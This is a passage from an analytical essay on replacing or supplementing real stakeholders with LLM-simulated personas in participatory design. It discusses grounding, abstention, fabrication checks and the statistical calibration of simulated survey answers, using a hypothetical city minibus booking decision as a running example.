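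Real people, nine professionals and six relatives of stroke patients, then talked to the robot. The relatives brought their own questions and described the patient at home. They gave the robot an average usability score of 87 out of 100, and the professionals gave it 73. The robot's replies to their questions were less repetitive than its replies to synthetic questions, and the researchers found no contradictions in them. In response to the experts' comments, the researchers revised the prompts to make replies more clinical and less general.

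No patient took part, so the study never compared the synthetic patients with the people they imitated. The relatives who took part could not stand in for the patients. One came on behalf of a 61-year-old man whose rehabilitation plan included exercises for slurred speech, and talking with that relative did not test whether the robot would understand him. Relatives and patients may also want different things, just as carers and autistic people differ over treatment.

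### Officials who corrected an evacuation

The project that changed most in practice also gave people the longest time to criticise the simulation. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency team. They first tried simulating online rumours, then simulated the evacuation of the stadium where the university holds its graduation ceremony. GPT-4.1 determined where each simulated person went and what messages they sent, while ordinary rules controlled how they walked.

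| Round | Simulated people | What the officials or the researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 students discussing a lockdown online | Nobody could check it, because much of the real discussion would be in private channels |
| Second, early April 2025 | 500 students leaving a simplified stadium | It had no aisles, volunteers or disabled people, and the crowd was too small |
| Third, late April 2025 | 3,000 people, some with limited mobility, and volunteer coordinators | Relatives and friends were missing, though they made up more than half of the real crowd |
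| Fourth, June 2025 | Nearly 13,000 people, including relatives and friends | The movement matched what officials saw when a ceremony ended normally |
| Fifth, August 2025 | A similar crowd facing a storm or a bomb threat | No real emergency was available for comparison |

The officials' corrections contained knowledge that had not come up in the initial interviews. One official, seeing every simulated student walk at the same speed, asked about people who would need the exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate would probably bring at least two relatives, and a colleague added that families would arrange to meet at a landmark such as the goalpost. Li and colleagues conclude that a wrong simulation can be useful because experts want to fix it. This seems right, but only for errors that somebody in the room can recognise. If the minibus dispatcher were not at the meeting, the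 simulation of the riders could omit dialysis and nobody would object.

However, the officials were already confident in the third version of the simulation, and they used recordings of it to train volunteers before the ceremony in May 2025. The researchers learned that students looking for their families caused the worst congestion only when they watched that ceremony. The simulation used for training had left out more than half of the crowd. Watching real people let the team correct the error within a month, but it could have lasted for years at a school or hospital with no regular event to watch.

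By August, the simulation had led to three proposals. The officials adopted the proposals to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The third proposal, to open an unused exit, went to a feasibility review. In the simulation, opening the exit reduced by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave. An official also suggested a temporary gate behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea when it showed less benefit in the simulation.

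This was participatory design for the officials, who helped shape a tool for their own work, but not for the graduates and their families. The researchers compared the simulated crowd only with footage of people leaving an ordinary ceremony. They did not ask wheelchair users, for example, how they would want to get out in a storm. They also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

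### Personas that start a conversation with young people

Personas can give people something concrete to discuss, so that the feedback comes from people rather than from the personas. In *Lived Experience in Dialogue*, Guan, Giri and colleagues (2025) studied how a chatbot that supports mental well-being should adapt to people aged 15 to 24. They worked with 38 young people, parents and youth care workers, and focused on young people from marginalised backgrounds. The personas were fictional profiles of young people, which Guan and colleagues describe as co-created and, in one place, as "youth-authored". The participants discussed these profiles, and no model played the characters or answered for them.

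Guan and colleagues found three themes in what participants said: the chatbot should respond to a young person's situation at that moment, have clear limits and refer people to help offline, and encourage reflection and independence. The researchers turned these into design features and sample dialogues for training a model. The wish for limits is particularly interesting after Alice, because people who may have to live with a system sometimes want it to do less, and feedback from a simulated customer that approves every new feature is unlikely to reveal this.

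The study does not prove that the 38 people gave better answers than a model would have, because the researchers did not simulate them for comparison. It is also groundwork for a chatbot, so it does not show that the finished product will help anyone. Parents and care workers can also misjudge what young people want, and Guan and colleagues note that the three groups' expectations often differ sharply. But the young people took part and could disagree with the adults, whereas the stroke patients could not disagree with their relatives, nor Montreal's residents with their avatars.

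### An argument that does not depend on accuracy

Most of the criticism so far would lose its force if simulations became accurate enough. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, make an argument that would not. They reviewed proposals to replace human participants with generative AI in AI development, psychology and user research, and found that common aims were to cut costs and make data more diverse. They argue that replacement conflicts with the values that work with human participants is supposed to serve, including representation and inclusion. Applied to the minibus, the argument might run as follows:

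1. Closing the phone line would affect riders' lives, so the city owes them a say in the decision as well as a good service.
2. Representation: anyone who speaks for riders must be connected to them, for example by being a rider, by being chosen by riders or by having to answer to them.
3. Inclusion: riders are included only if they themselves can influence the decision.
4. Power: to have influence, riders must be able to object to the city's question and to withdraw from the process.
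5. A simulated rider is not connected to riders in this way, gives them no influence and has no power to object or withdraw, even if all its answers are accurate.
6. Therefore, if the city replaces riders with simulated riders, it denies them the say it owes them.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which doesn't hold for every decision. If the city is choosing between two shades of blue for the app's buttons, it probably owes riders only a readable screen, so a good prediction would be enough. The argument is much stronger when people could lose something they rely on, such as the phone line.

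The premise about representation depends on which meaning of the word is intended. A sample represents a population by resembling it, and an accurate simulation could do that. A union delegate represents workers because they chose her and can replace her, though she may be quite untypical of them. Someone who defends simulated stakeholders as "representative" has at most shown the first kind, while participatory design, with its roots in trade unions, mainly sought the second.

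Inclusion and power are separate from the content of the answers, though easily confused with it. A model can generate an objection such as "Why are you asking about an app when the buses are late?", but staff can delete that row from the spreadsheet without consequence. A rider who made the same objection at a meeting could repeat it, bring her neighbours to the next meeting, or tell a newspaper that the city had ignored her. She could also walk out, and the city would have to explain why its riders had left. Her power lies in what she can do if the city ignores her, and no improvement in the model's answers would reproduce it.

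Digital twins also raise a problem when a participant withdraws. Suppose a rider lets the city build a twin from her survey answers and later leaves the project. Unless the city deletes the twin, it can keep answering in her place. An ordinary persona does not represent a particular person, so there is no one to withdraw, and the people whose writing trained the model were probably never asked about the minibus.

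This argument also applies in part to ordinary surveys, which give people very little power. Someone who fills in the city's questionnaire cannot change the questions or see how the staff use the answers, which is why Arnstein thought surveys a sham when cities used them alone. But surveyed riders still have a little power, because they learn of the plan and can refuse to answer, write a complaint in the margin or contact a councillor. A city can simulate riders' answers without telling them that there is a plan.

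### Interviewing a model

In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers, who study people through methods such as long interviews, what they thought of simulated participants. The researchers questioned a language model as if it were a participant. They were sceptical at first, then surprised to see stories similar to those from their own studies.

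Their opinion changed again as the conversations continued and they found that the answers lacked context and the concreteness of a real account. They also objected that a simulated participant leaves real people no chance to consent or to shape how they are described, and they worried that the practice would make qualitative research look less legitimate. Kapania and colleagues call this a "surrogate effect", in which a technology takes the place of people and obscures them.

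These findings are the opinions of people with a professional interest in human interviews. They also knew they were talking to a model, which may have made them look harder for faults. But their first reaction went against that interest, which makes it more believable. It also suggests that a quick trial is a poor way to judge a simulated stakeholder, since the first few answers may be the most impressive. The city's staff could have the same problem if they read one reply from each of 1,000 personas, because every reply would be a first answer.

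Better models could weaken the objections about context and concreteness, but not the one about consent. A more accurate simulation still does not obtain people's consent, just as it does not give riders power.

### Replies that defend a supplement

Schmidt and colleagues, who likened a model to a store of people's experiences, defend the use of simulated users in the early stages of design. The best argument for this is that it saves participants' time. If a model can reveal a confusing question or a broken screen, a team should not take up an hour of a disabled person's time to find it. The stroke project supports this argument well, because a patient gains nothing from being the first to notice that the robot has mixed up left and right. The evacuation project shows another benefit, since its flawed simulation drew out knowledge that interviews had missed.

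This reply defends using simulation to supplement people. It is compatible with the argument about representation and power, so long as riders come in later and can still overturn what the simulation suggested. That may be hard in practice. Suppose the city used a process like Montreal's to choose three booking apps, then invited riders to pick one. It could truthfully say that real people made the final choice, but the riders would have come too late to say that they wanted to keep the phone line or that the money should go on more buses. Early use of simulation can therefore be the most influential, because choices made early in a project limit what people can decide later.

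The burden of participation is a second reason to use simulations. Yu and McKinley list the difficulty of organising meetings, the cost of paying people, tiredness during long sessions and participants dropping out. The real process for Montreal's 2050 plan began in about 2019 and had completed only two of its six phases by 2024. Participation also burdens residents, often more than it burdens the people who call for it. The same small group of disabled people may get invitations from every department that wants to hear from disabled people, and Tomitsch and colleagues point out that a workshop about a recent disaster can bring back trauma.

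This is also a persuasive argument for using simulation as a supplement, so that the city asks people fewer and better questions. The city could use a model to shorten its questionnaire, and it could look through old complaints before troubling anyone. But the same facts are a much weaker argument for replacing people. If taking part is a burden, the city can pay people, meet them on the minibus, let them send a voice message or let them decline. A rider who declines has decided that the meeting is not worth her time. If the city simulates her instead, it makes that decision for her. Much of the saving also goes to the city, while the riders live with the consequences if the answer is wrong.

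### Replies that defend replacement

The strongest argument for replacing human stakeholders with simulated ones concerns people whom nobody was going to consult. Most decisions are made without the well-run workshop that critics tend to compare simulations with. A supplier may choose the wording of an error message without asking any riders. Some people are too ill to take part, or avoid the council because of their immigration status, and future residents and wetlands cannot be consulted at all. In such cases a simulated stakeholder displaces nobody, and it may remind the people in the room of an interest they would have ignored, much as happened with Sage.

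The reply is right that a poor reminder can be better than none. This argument is strongest for the wetland and for future residents, because nobody could obtain their answers. Even there, designers could use other stand-ins, such as an ecologist who can lose her reputation if she is wrong. When people could answer, not asking them is a decision that somebody made. The designers of the rehabilitation robot had included a keyboard and picture board for patients who cannot speak, so they knew of ways in which some of those patients might have answered. The people nobody asks also often belong to groups that models have the least information about or describe from an outsider's perspective. Once a group is simulated, people may stop noticing that its members are absent.

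A defender of replacement could go further and reject the first premise, arguing that riders want a minibus that comes when they need it and that few want a role in municipal governance. Real meetings attract people with free time and strong opinions. In the flood workshops, one participant thought Sage had usefully taken power away from a "squeaky wheel" who had dominated the discussion. If a simulation accurately predicted everyone's needs, including those of people who never come to meetings, the resulting service might be fairer than one designed in a meeting.

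This is a disagreement about what participation is for, and no experiment will settle it. Someone who values participation only for its results should accept a perfect simulation, but someone who thinks people have a right to a say should not. Even those who value only the results would need to know that the simulation was accurate about the riders and the decision in question. None of the projects here had a simulation known to be that accurate, and the city could check the accuracy of one only by asking riders. It would also be odd to assume that riders care only about results without asking them.

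## Tools that show their sources and decline to answer

Software can remove some unsupported feedback before anyone asks the riders. It can ground replies in records from real people, and it can abstain, which means declining to answer when it has no evidence for an answer. With both in place, the invented hip operation would probably not have reached the city's spreadsheet, because no rider's record mentions it.

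### How a grounded persona answers

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model replies. For the minibus, it might work like this:

1. The city collects interviews, complaint letters and reviews from real riders, and records who said what and when.
2. Software cuts this material into passages. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
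3. When a staff member asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding too and finds the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), where *q* and *d* are the lists for the question and the passage. The nearer it is to 1, the closer the match.
4. The software sends the model the persona, the question and the closest passages, with an instruction to use nothing else.
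5. The model writes a reply in character and cites a passage for each claim.
6. If no passage bears on the question, the persona says so and stops.

The last three steps depend on the model following instructions, and the procedure doesn't prevent it from adding details that aren't in any passage.

*Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool of this kind, built to help designers learn about people with Down syndrome. The team collected material from YouTube, the Canadian Down Syndrome Society and other advocacy sources, and sorted it into employment, education and family. One profile includes the line "I have exceptional memory skills that greatly aid me in my work", which sounds more like promotional material for employers than a person talking. The six designers and researchers who tried the tool wanted more information about the data behind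 the personas and a better balance between abilities and constraints.

### PersonaCite and its practitioners

*PERSONACITE*, by Truss (2026) of the software company Adobe, describes a more recent prototype that retrieves evidence at every turn of the conversation. The system, PersonaCite, imports what customers have written on social media and other channels, identifies topics and derives personas from them. Users can interview a persona or ask it to react to a design, such as a drawing of a screen. The persona may claim only what the retrieved posts support, and must otherwise acknowledge that it lacks evidence.

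The paper describes the citations as sources for each response, but also as a summary that is written after the conversation and links each claim to a post. Software that looks for a source afterwards may find a post that resembles the claim even if the claim did not come from it.

During a three-month project, fourteen practitioners from fields such as design, product management and social media tried the prototype in calls of 30 to 60 minutes. Only one was listed as a user researcher. They liked being able to test several ideas without waiting to recruit users, and they valued the citations and the refusals. One, who worked in social intelligence, still said, "I need to know that it's true."

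They still worried that a persona might go slightly beyond its evidence, and they could not easily tell one customer's opinion from a general pattern. They also wanted to know how good the data was and whether it represented the customers in question. Truss proposes a "Persona Provenance Card" for each persona that lists where and when the data came from, which model the system uses, how many people and messages the persona is based on, and which topics the data does not cover.

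A card like this would have helped the minibus supplier, who saw only the words "resident research". But Truss also argues that the central risk of AI personas is "not inaccuracy, but implicit limitations". This goes too far for a decision like closing the phone line, because a clearly labelled answer can still be wrong. Practitioners found PersonaCite's design reassuring, but the study did not check whether its answers were correct, so it does not show that their reassurance was justified.

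### The minibus question, with and without interviews

Suppose the city asks such a tool, "Would you accept booking by app instead of by phone, and why?" In one case, the city has recently interviewed 24 riders about how they book, and in the other, it has only interviews about seats and punctuality.

| | Booking interviews on file | Only seat and punctuality interviews on file |
|---|---|---|
| Closest passages | "I ring from the ward when they unhook me" (rider 7); "The line shuts at five and I remember at nine" (rider 12); "My hands shake, I hit the wrong thing" (rider 19) | "The back seat is too high" (rider 3); "It was late twice last week" (rider 5) |
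| A well-behaved reply | Rider 12 would like to book in the evening. Rider 7 needs to call when treatment ends, and rider 19 has trouble with small buttons. None of them mentioned an app. | The interviews contain nothing about booking, so there is no answer. |

With the right interviews, the tool finds the dialysis problem that 1,000 ungrounded replies missed. It doesn't give a percentage, because three passages are too few to support one. Without those interviews, a script that ran all 1,000 personas through the tool would fill the spreadsheet with refusals. That would be a better result than 78%, because the city would know it has to ask someone.

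A real city's files would probably fall somewhere in between, with many complaints about waiting on hold and nothing about apps. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on this kind of case, where they should answer part of a question and decline the rest, whereas the earlier tests it reviews score a single answer per question. *CLADE* (2026) points out that existing checks can detect that evidence is incomplete but don't identify what is missing. If a tool reported that "No rider has said whether they own a smartphone", the city could ask about it in the next interview, while a general warning about limited data is easy to ignore. Kaate and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable questions suggests that a partial answer can mislead people even when it mentions the gap.

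### When a model should refuse but doesn't

Refusal works best when the software finds nothing relevant. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) put the same factual questions to three small language models with different supporting passages. When the answer was missing and the prompt told the models to abstain, they answered at most 3% of the time. When the passages included fluent support for a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Larger models may do better, but the weakness is worrying for the city, whose files might contain the app supplier's brochure. A search for riders' views on the app would find a brochure line such as "Disabled passengers love booking on their phones."

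Models can also refuse too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about 26% of the time even though it had enough information, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, did so 12% of the time. Both models are now old. A team that assumed every refusal meant the information was missing could wrongly conclude that no rider had mentioned a problem recorded in its own files.

The search itself can cause the same mistake. Rider 7's sentence about ringing from the ward contains neither "app" nor "booking". An embedding search may still match it to the question, but if it ranks eleventh and the software passes only ten passages to the model, the model never receives it. Staff can catch some of these misses by searching the files themselves for words such as "hospital" and "ring".

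### What a citation leaves open

A reply can cite a real passage that does not support it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists several causes: a model may misread the passage, add invented content, or rely on what it learned in training. If a rider said, "I'd book by app if my daughter did it for me," a persona could cite her for "I'd book by app." The link would work and the quoted words would be in the file, but her condition would be missing, as it was on the city's slide.

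More source material reduces such errors without eliminating them. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, used published interviews with 1,000 public figures and tested simulations of 100 of them on 30,355 questions from their later interviews. They had three AI models judge how often a reply contradicted facts from those later interviews:

| What the simulation received | GPT-4o as judge | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge |
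|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name only | 7.1% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| 100 relevant answers from earlier interviews | 6.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 earlier answers in date order | 5.7% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

The choice of judge made more difference than the grounding. Some contradictions may also have arisen because people changed their minds between interviews. On the other hand, the model's training data already included some information about these public figures, and it would include none about the minibus riders.

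Often the source material has no passage that answers the question. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults about themselves for about an hour each. The participants then chose what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of these choices when given the full transcripts and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Guessing the most popular answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

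GPT-5 had to give a short rationale for each prediction and could add up to two word-for-word quotations, so its wrong answers could look well documented. A second AI model examined 453 of the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In most of these cases, the transcript did contain something related, such as a general value or habit. For example, a rider who says "I like to be independent" might want either the app or the phone line, depending on which she can use without help.

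Su and colleagues also found signs that a citation checker who already knows the answer may see support that isn't there. When the auditing model knew the person's choice and GPT-5's prediction, it found supporting evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. When it judged the transcripts without that knowledge, GPT-5 was almost as accurate where the auditor found no evidence (41%) as where it found some (43%). The auditors were AI models. The interviews were also about personality rather than the dilemmas, so interviews about booking a bus should be more useful to the city. Even so, its staff would do well to read the cited passages before they read the persona's reply.

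Grounding also cannot supply the views of people who are absent from the records. If the city held its interviews at a day centre on weekday mornings, it might have missed riders who were at dialysis. The tool would not abstain from a question about booking, because it would have plenty of passages from other riders. A provenance card could list the day centre and the number of riders, but somebody would still have to notice who was missing. Reviews and social media posts also leave out riders who never post.

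The practitioners' worry about a single opinion is also justified, because retrieval ranks passages by how close they are to the question, not by how many people agree with them. Suppose one of the 24 riders loves her phone and mentions apps nine times. The five closest passages may all come from her, and the persona would then welcome the app with five citations from one person. Showing "1 of 24 riders" beside the reply would fix this. Merging several riders into one persona creates another problem. The persona might say that it rings from the ward, remembers its bookings at nine in the evening and has shaky hands. Each statement would have a source, but no single rider fits all three.

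### Counting words to find inventions

A team with thousands of replies cannot check every citation by hand, so it may want software to estimate how many are invented. Maiorano (2026) tried this on simulated users of a software product in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*. For each simulation, Maiorano gave a model a persona, a task and the text on a screen, and asked for structured feedback, including one problem and a suggested fix.

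The measure of grounding was the share of words in the feedback that also appeared in the screen text:

grounding = words in the reply that are also on the screen / all words counted in the reply.

The software flagged a reply as a probable fabrication if this share was below 0.25. It flagged between 95% and 100% of replies in each of the 30 combinations of model and method tested, with 60 simulations per combination.

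This does not mean that nearly all the feedback was invented. Maiorano explains that the software ignored short words and common interface terms such as "button", "menu" and "screen", which a reply about a screen is most likely to share with the screen's text. For example, if the screen has a menu button and the reply is "menu button unclear", two of the three words match, giving a score of 0.67. Without "menu" and "button", only "unclear" remains, and the score falls to 0. Some replies were also in Indonesian, which would lower the overlap further if the screen text was in English.

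A better list of ignored words would make the scores less extreme, but it would not turn word overlap into a test of truth. Suppose the minibus app's screen reads "Book a trip. Choose pick-up time. Choose return time. Confirm trip." Leaving out words of one or two letters, two replies would score as follows:

| Reply | What it is | Words that match | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I confirm my return trip every time" | An invented experience with an app that does not exist | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
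| "Dialysis patients cannot know when treatment will end" | A real obstacle for riders | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The measure passes the false reply and flags the true one. Objections about something the designers left out will tend to score badly because it is not on the screen.

Maiorano suggests that the measure can still compare methods, since the same bias affects them all. That is reasonable in principle, but the scores here differ little, as 95% and 100% of 60 replies are only three replies apart. GPT-5.2 scored 100% throughout because its output had broken down almost completely, so the measure also failed to distinguish invented content from malfunction.

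Maiorano also had an AI judge look for unsupported statements. In one example, it flagged a complaint about "threshold sliders" as unsupported by the screen text. In another, it accepted a complaint about unclear threshold sliders and flagged only the suggested fix. It reported a confidence of 0.8 both times.

The "proxy validation" in the title is a separate check that compares the types of problem in the simulated feedback with those in public app reviews, support messages and software bug reports. The main measure takes each type's share of the problems in the two sources being compared, then divides the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. If all the simulated problems were about navigation, but reviews were 10% navigation, 50% slowness and 40% errors, the overlap would be 0.1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Maiorano's simulations, almost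 every problem was similarly about navigation, while one set of reviews was mostly about slowness and errors. The best match with app reviews was 0.128, for the Indonesian app Gojek, and it fell to zero when he repeatedly resampled the data.

This check was useful for showing that the simulation kept producing one type of complaint. It could not show whether any complaint was right, because the reviews were of other products. Negative reviews of a dating app, for example, can't show whether a slider in different software needs a label.

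### Simulated interviews as rehearsal

*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rehearsim, a system that lets researchers practise an interview before they meet anyone. It avoids some of these problems because it doesn't treat the simulated answers as findings. Rehearsim suggests subgroups of the population, builds profiles from published research, answers the researcher's questions in character and sorts the answers into themes. A checking program flags replies that miss the question, contradict earlier ones or include unsupported personal details.

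Researchers can trace a theme back to the reply it came from, and details of a profile to a passage in a paper, but neither source contains a participant's words. For the minibus, a profile detail might come from a study of older people and smartphones, which would explain why the profile has that trait but would not be evidence about the city's riders.

Twenty-one qualitative researchers tried Rehearsim on their own study plans, and 17 changed the scope, the people they meant to recruit or the questions. One was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others, and had planned to recruit AI users in general. After Rehearsim suggested a group of people who avoid AI, she decided to include users with negative views of it. Another noticed that none of the simulated answers mentioned accountability, and added a question about it. She noticed the omission only because she already knew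 enough to expect the topic to come up.

Nine of the researchers said the simulation made interviewing too easy or lacked the difficulty of real conversations. One researcher who studies deaf and hard-of-hearing people said the simulated participants' language was too advanced for her to practise rephrasing questions. A model may infer what a researcher meant by a question that would confuse a person, so its smooth answer can hide the flaw in the question. Other researchers feared they would carry the generated themes into real interviews, or later misremember a simulated answer as a real one.

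It is unclear how much the study plans improved. Zhang and colleagues compared the aspects of each plan that the researchers felt had changed with those that had been revised on paper, and the two agreed in only 51.8% of cases. In most mismatches, the researchers felt that an aspect had changed but had not revised it. There was no comparison group, so some of the benefit may have come from the researchers spending up to two hours rethinking their own questions.

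One researcher considered exploring a surprising theme but didn't change her plan because "it's AI". She was right not to treat the theme as a finding, but it might still have been worth asking about. If a simulated minibus rider mentioned waiting on a hospital ward, the city's staff could ask the dispatcher whether that ever happens instead of dismissing it.

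## Checking simulated feedback against real people

Asking the dispatcher whether riders ever wait on a ward is human validation on a very small scale. The city needs to ask more people and do some arithmetic to validate the 78% figure, and talk with riders to validate the reasons in the spreadsheet.

### Why a past match does not license a new use

Researchers often show that simulated and human answers agree on some questions, then rely on the simulation for related questions that they have not put to people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it cannot support firm conclusions about people. A city would be taking this approach if it relied on simulated answers to new questions, without asking residents, because the model's earlier answers had come within two points of the city's published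 2024 survey on bus fares.

One reason is that the model may have seen the fare survey's results in its training data. If so, the close match shows only that it can reproduce a published result, which is no help with an app that exists only as drawings. The city could not rule this out, because the companies behind the largest models typically do not release their training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a statistical framework for using these models in research, raises the same doubt about simulations that reproduce published experiments. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, and only one of those studies tested predictions on new scenarios.

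Small errors can also ruin a comparison between groups. Suppose half of the riders are over 70, and the model overestimates their acceptance of the app by five points and underestimates everyone else's by five. The overall figure is right, but if older riders are really ten points less willing to use the app, the simulation shows no difference between the age groups. Hullman and colleagues describe a computer demonstration by Egami and co-authors in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When the researchers used those labels in a further analysis, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

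In Cui and co-authors' study of 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A high match rate can therefore be misleading, because a model that produces effects almost everywhere will match most experiments that found one. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that simulated participants can reveal the presence and direction of an effect, though they may get its size and its variation between groups wrong. For the minibus, a simulation might correctly suggest that longer booking hours would please riders without showing whether they would please 5% or 50% of them.

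A past match supports a sound but narrow generalisation if the test questions were chosen at random. The city could list every question it might ask about bookings, say 200, and put 40 of them, chosen at random, to riders. The model's average error on those 40 is then a fair estimate of its average error on the other 160, even if it has memorised some of the answers. But the average does not show which of the 160 simulated answers are badly wrong, and the answer about the phone line might be one of them.

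### Correcting the 78% with 100 riders

Statistical calibration uses a smaller sample of people to estimate how wrong the simulation is, then corrects for it. Suppose the city picks 100 riders at random and asks whether they would accept booking by app. It also makes a persona for each of them from its records, without using their answers, and has the model answer the same question. The corrected figure is

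estimate = mean of *N* simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) over *n* real people.

Here *N* is the original 1,000 simulated answers and *n* is 100. The riders and their own simulations answer as follows:

| | Simulation accepts | Simulation declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider accepts | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Rider declines | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The simulation is 20 points too high among these riders, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 20 = 58%. This method improves on the raw simulation because its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, however bad the model is.

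But 58% is less precise than the 55% that the city got just by asking the riders. The difference between the human and simulated answer is +1 for 10 riders, −1 for 30 and 0 for the other 60. Its mean is −0.20 and its variance is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore

√(0.36/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The standard error for the 100 riders alone is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or 5.0 points. Adding 1,000 simulated answers made the estimate less precise, because the model was wrong about 40 of the 100 riders and those errors add noise.

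The remedy is to give the simulation less weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, analyse a version of the method that does this:

estimate = human mean + λ × (mean of *N* simulated answers − mean of *n* simulated answers),

λ = covariance of human and simulated answers / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of simulated answers].

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulation. In the minibus case the covariance is 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.0375 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so λ is about 0.18. The estimate becomes 55 + 0.18 × (78 − 75), or 55.5%, and the standard error falls to 4.9 points. A sample of 103 riders would be equally precise without the simulation, so the 1,000 simulated answers add about as much precision as three more phone calls.

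Even that is slightly optimistic, because the city has to estimate the weight from the same 100 riders. Mani and colleagues show that when answers follow a normal distribution, the weighted method beats people alone only if the correlation between human and simulated answers is above 1/√(*n* − 2). With 100 riders this threshold is 0.10, below the table's correlation of 0.17. With 20 riders it would be 0.24, and the city would do better to ignore the simulation. These thresholds are only a guide, because yes-or-no answers do not follow a normal distribution, but they show that calibration is least dependable when a team has very few people and would most like help.

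The method also assumes that the 1,000 personas and the 100 riders represent the same population. The city's staff invented the personas. If they included too many people who like technology, some of the gap between 78% and 75% comes from the staff's choices, and the correction does not remove it. Drawing the personas from the list of registered riders would fix this. The 100 riders must be representative too, because simulated answers cannot make up for riders the sample missed.

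### When simulated answers add more

How much the simulation adds depends on the correlation between its answers and those of the same people. If that correlation is ρ, the best weighting makes the combined sample as precise as *n* / [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)] people. For 100 riders and 1,000 simulated answers, this gives:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 103 |
| 0.30 | 109 |
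| 0.50 | 129 |
| 0.80 | 239 |

The simulation's overall bias does not appear in this formula. If riders rated the app out of ten and the model's rating was always exactly two points too high, the correlation would be perfect and the simulation would be very useful. A model with the right average would add nothing if its ratings didn't track which riders rated the app higher or lower. For the digital twins that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the squared correlations with people's own deviations from the average were low, ranging from 1.8% to 10.8%. As a rough guide, correlations of that size would make a sample of 100 people as informative as one of 102 to 111.

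The gains in practice have been similar. According to Hullman and colleagues, one team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones and got the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Better models might raise these figures, but people's own inconsistency limits how far.

A team with many questions can get more accurate results from its human sample by dividing it unequally. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, measure how much variance remains in each question after making the best use of the simulation. If the questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of people asked each one should be proportional to the square root of this remaining variance. For example, if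 it is 0.24 for a question about accepting the app and 0.06 for one about punctuality, the app question should get twice as many answers. Splitting 150 answers into 100 and 50, instead of 75 each, then reduces the combined squared error by 10%.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested this on a set of digital twins and on a large American election survey. Calibration alone reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Calibrating and also predicting which questions needed more human respondents reduced it by 11.4% and 10.5%. For 26 of the 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of the 133 in the other, the best weight for the simulation was zero. On those questions the remaining variance is the disagreement among people, so part of the gain probably comes from asking more people about divisive topics, an old idea in survey statistics that does not need a language model. The method also needs an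 archive of earlier questions with both human and simulated answers, which a polling firm may have but a city making a single decision about a phone line does not.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy with the human data alone. In the minibus case, they surely would. But a 10% gain might be worth the trouble in a large health study, where each extra participant is expensive and small improvements in precision matter.

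### A test that the simulation has to pass

A team might prefer to use the simulated figure uncorrected if it could show that the figure was close enough to the human one. An ordinary test for a difference is unsuitable because small samples seldom produce a significant result, so the city could pass by asking only a handful of riders. An equivalence test instead assumes that the simulation is wrong by at least a margin the city chooses in advance, say five points, until the data rule out an error that large in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the error must lie entirely between −5 and +5.

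The minibus simulation clearly fails. Its error among the 100 riders is 20 points with a standard error of 6, so the interval runs from about 10 to 30. No simulation with this much noise could pass with only 100 riders, because even if the average error were zero, the interval would extend about ten points on each side. The city would need at least 430 riders to bring the interval within the margin. With that many, it could estimate the acceptance rate to within five points from the riders' own answers, without any simulation.

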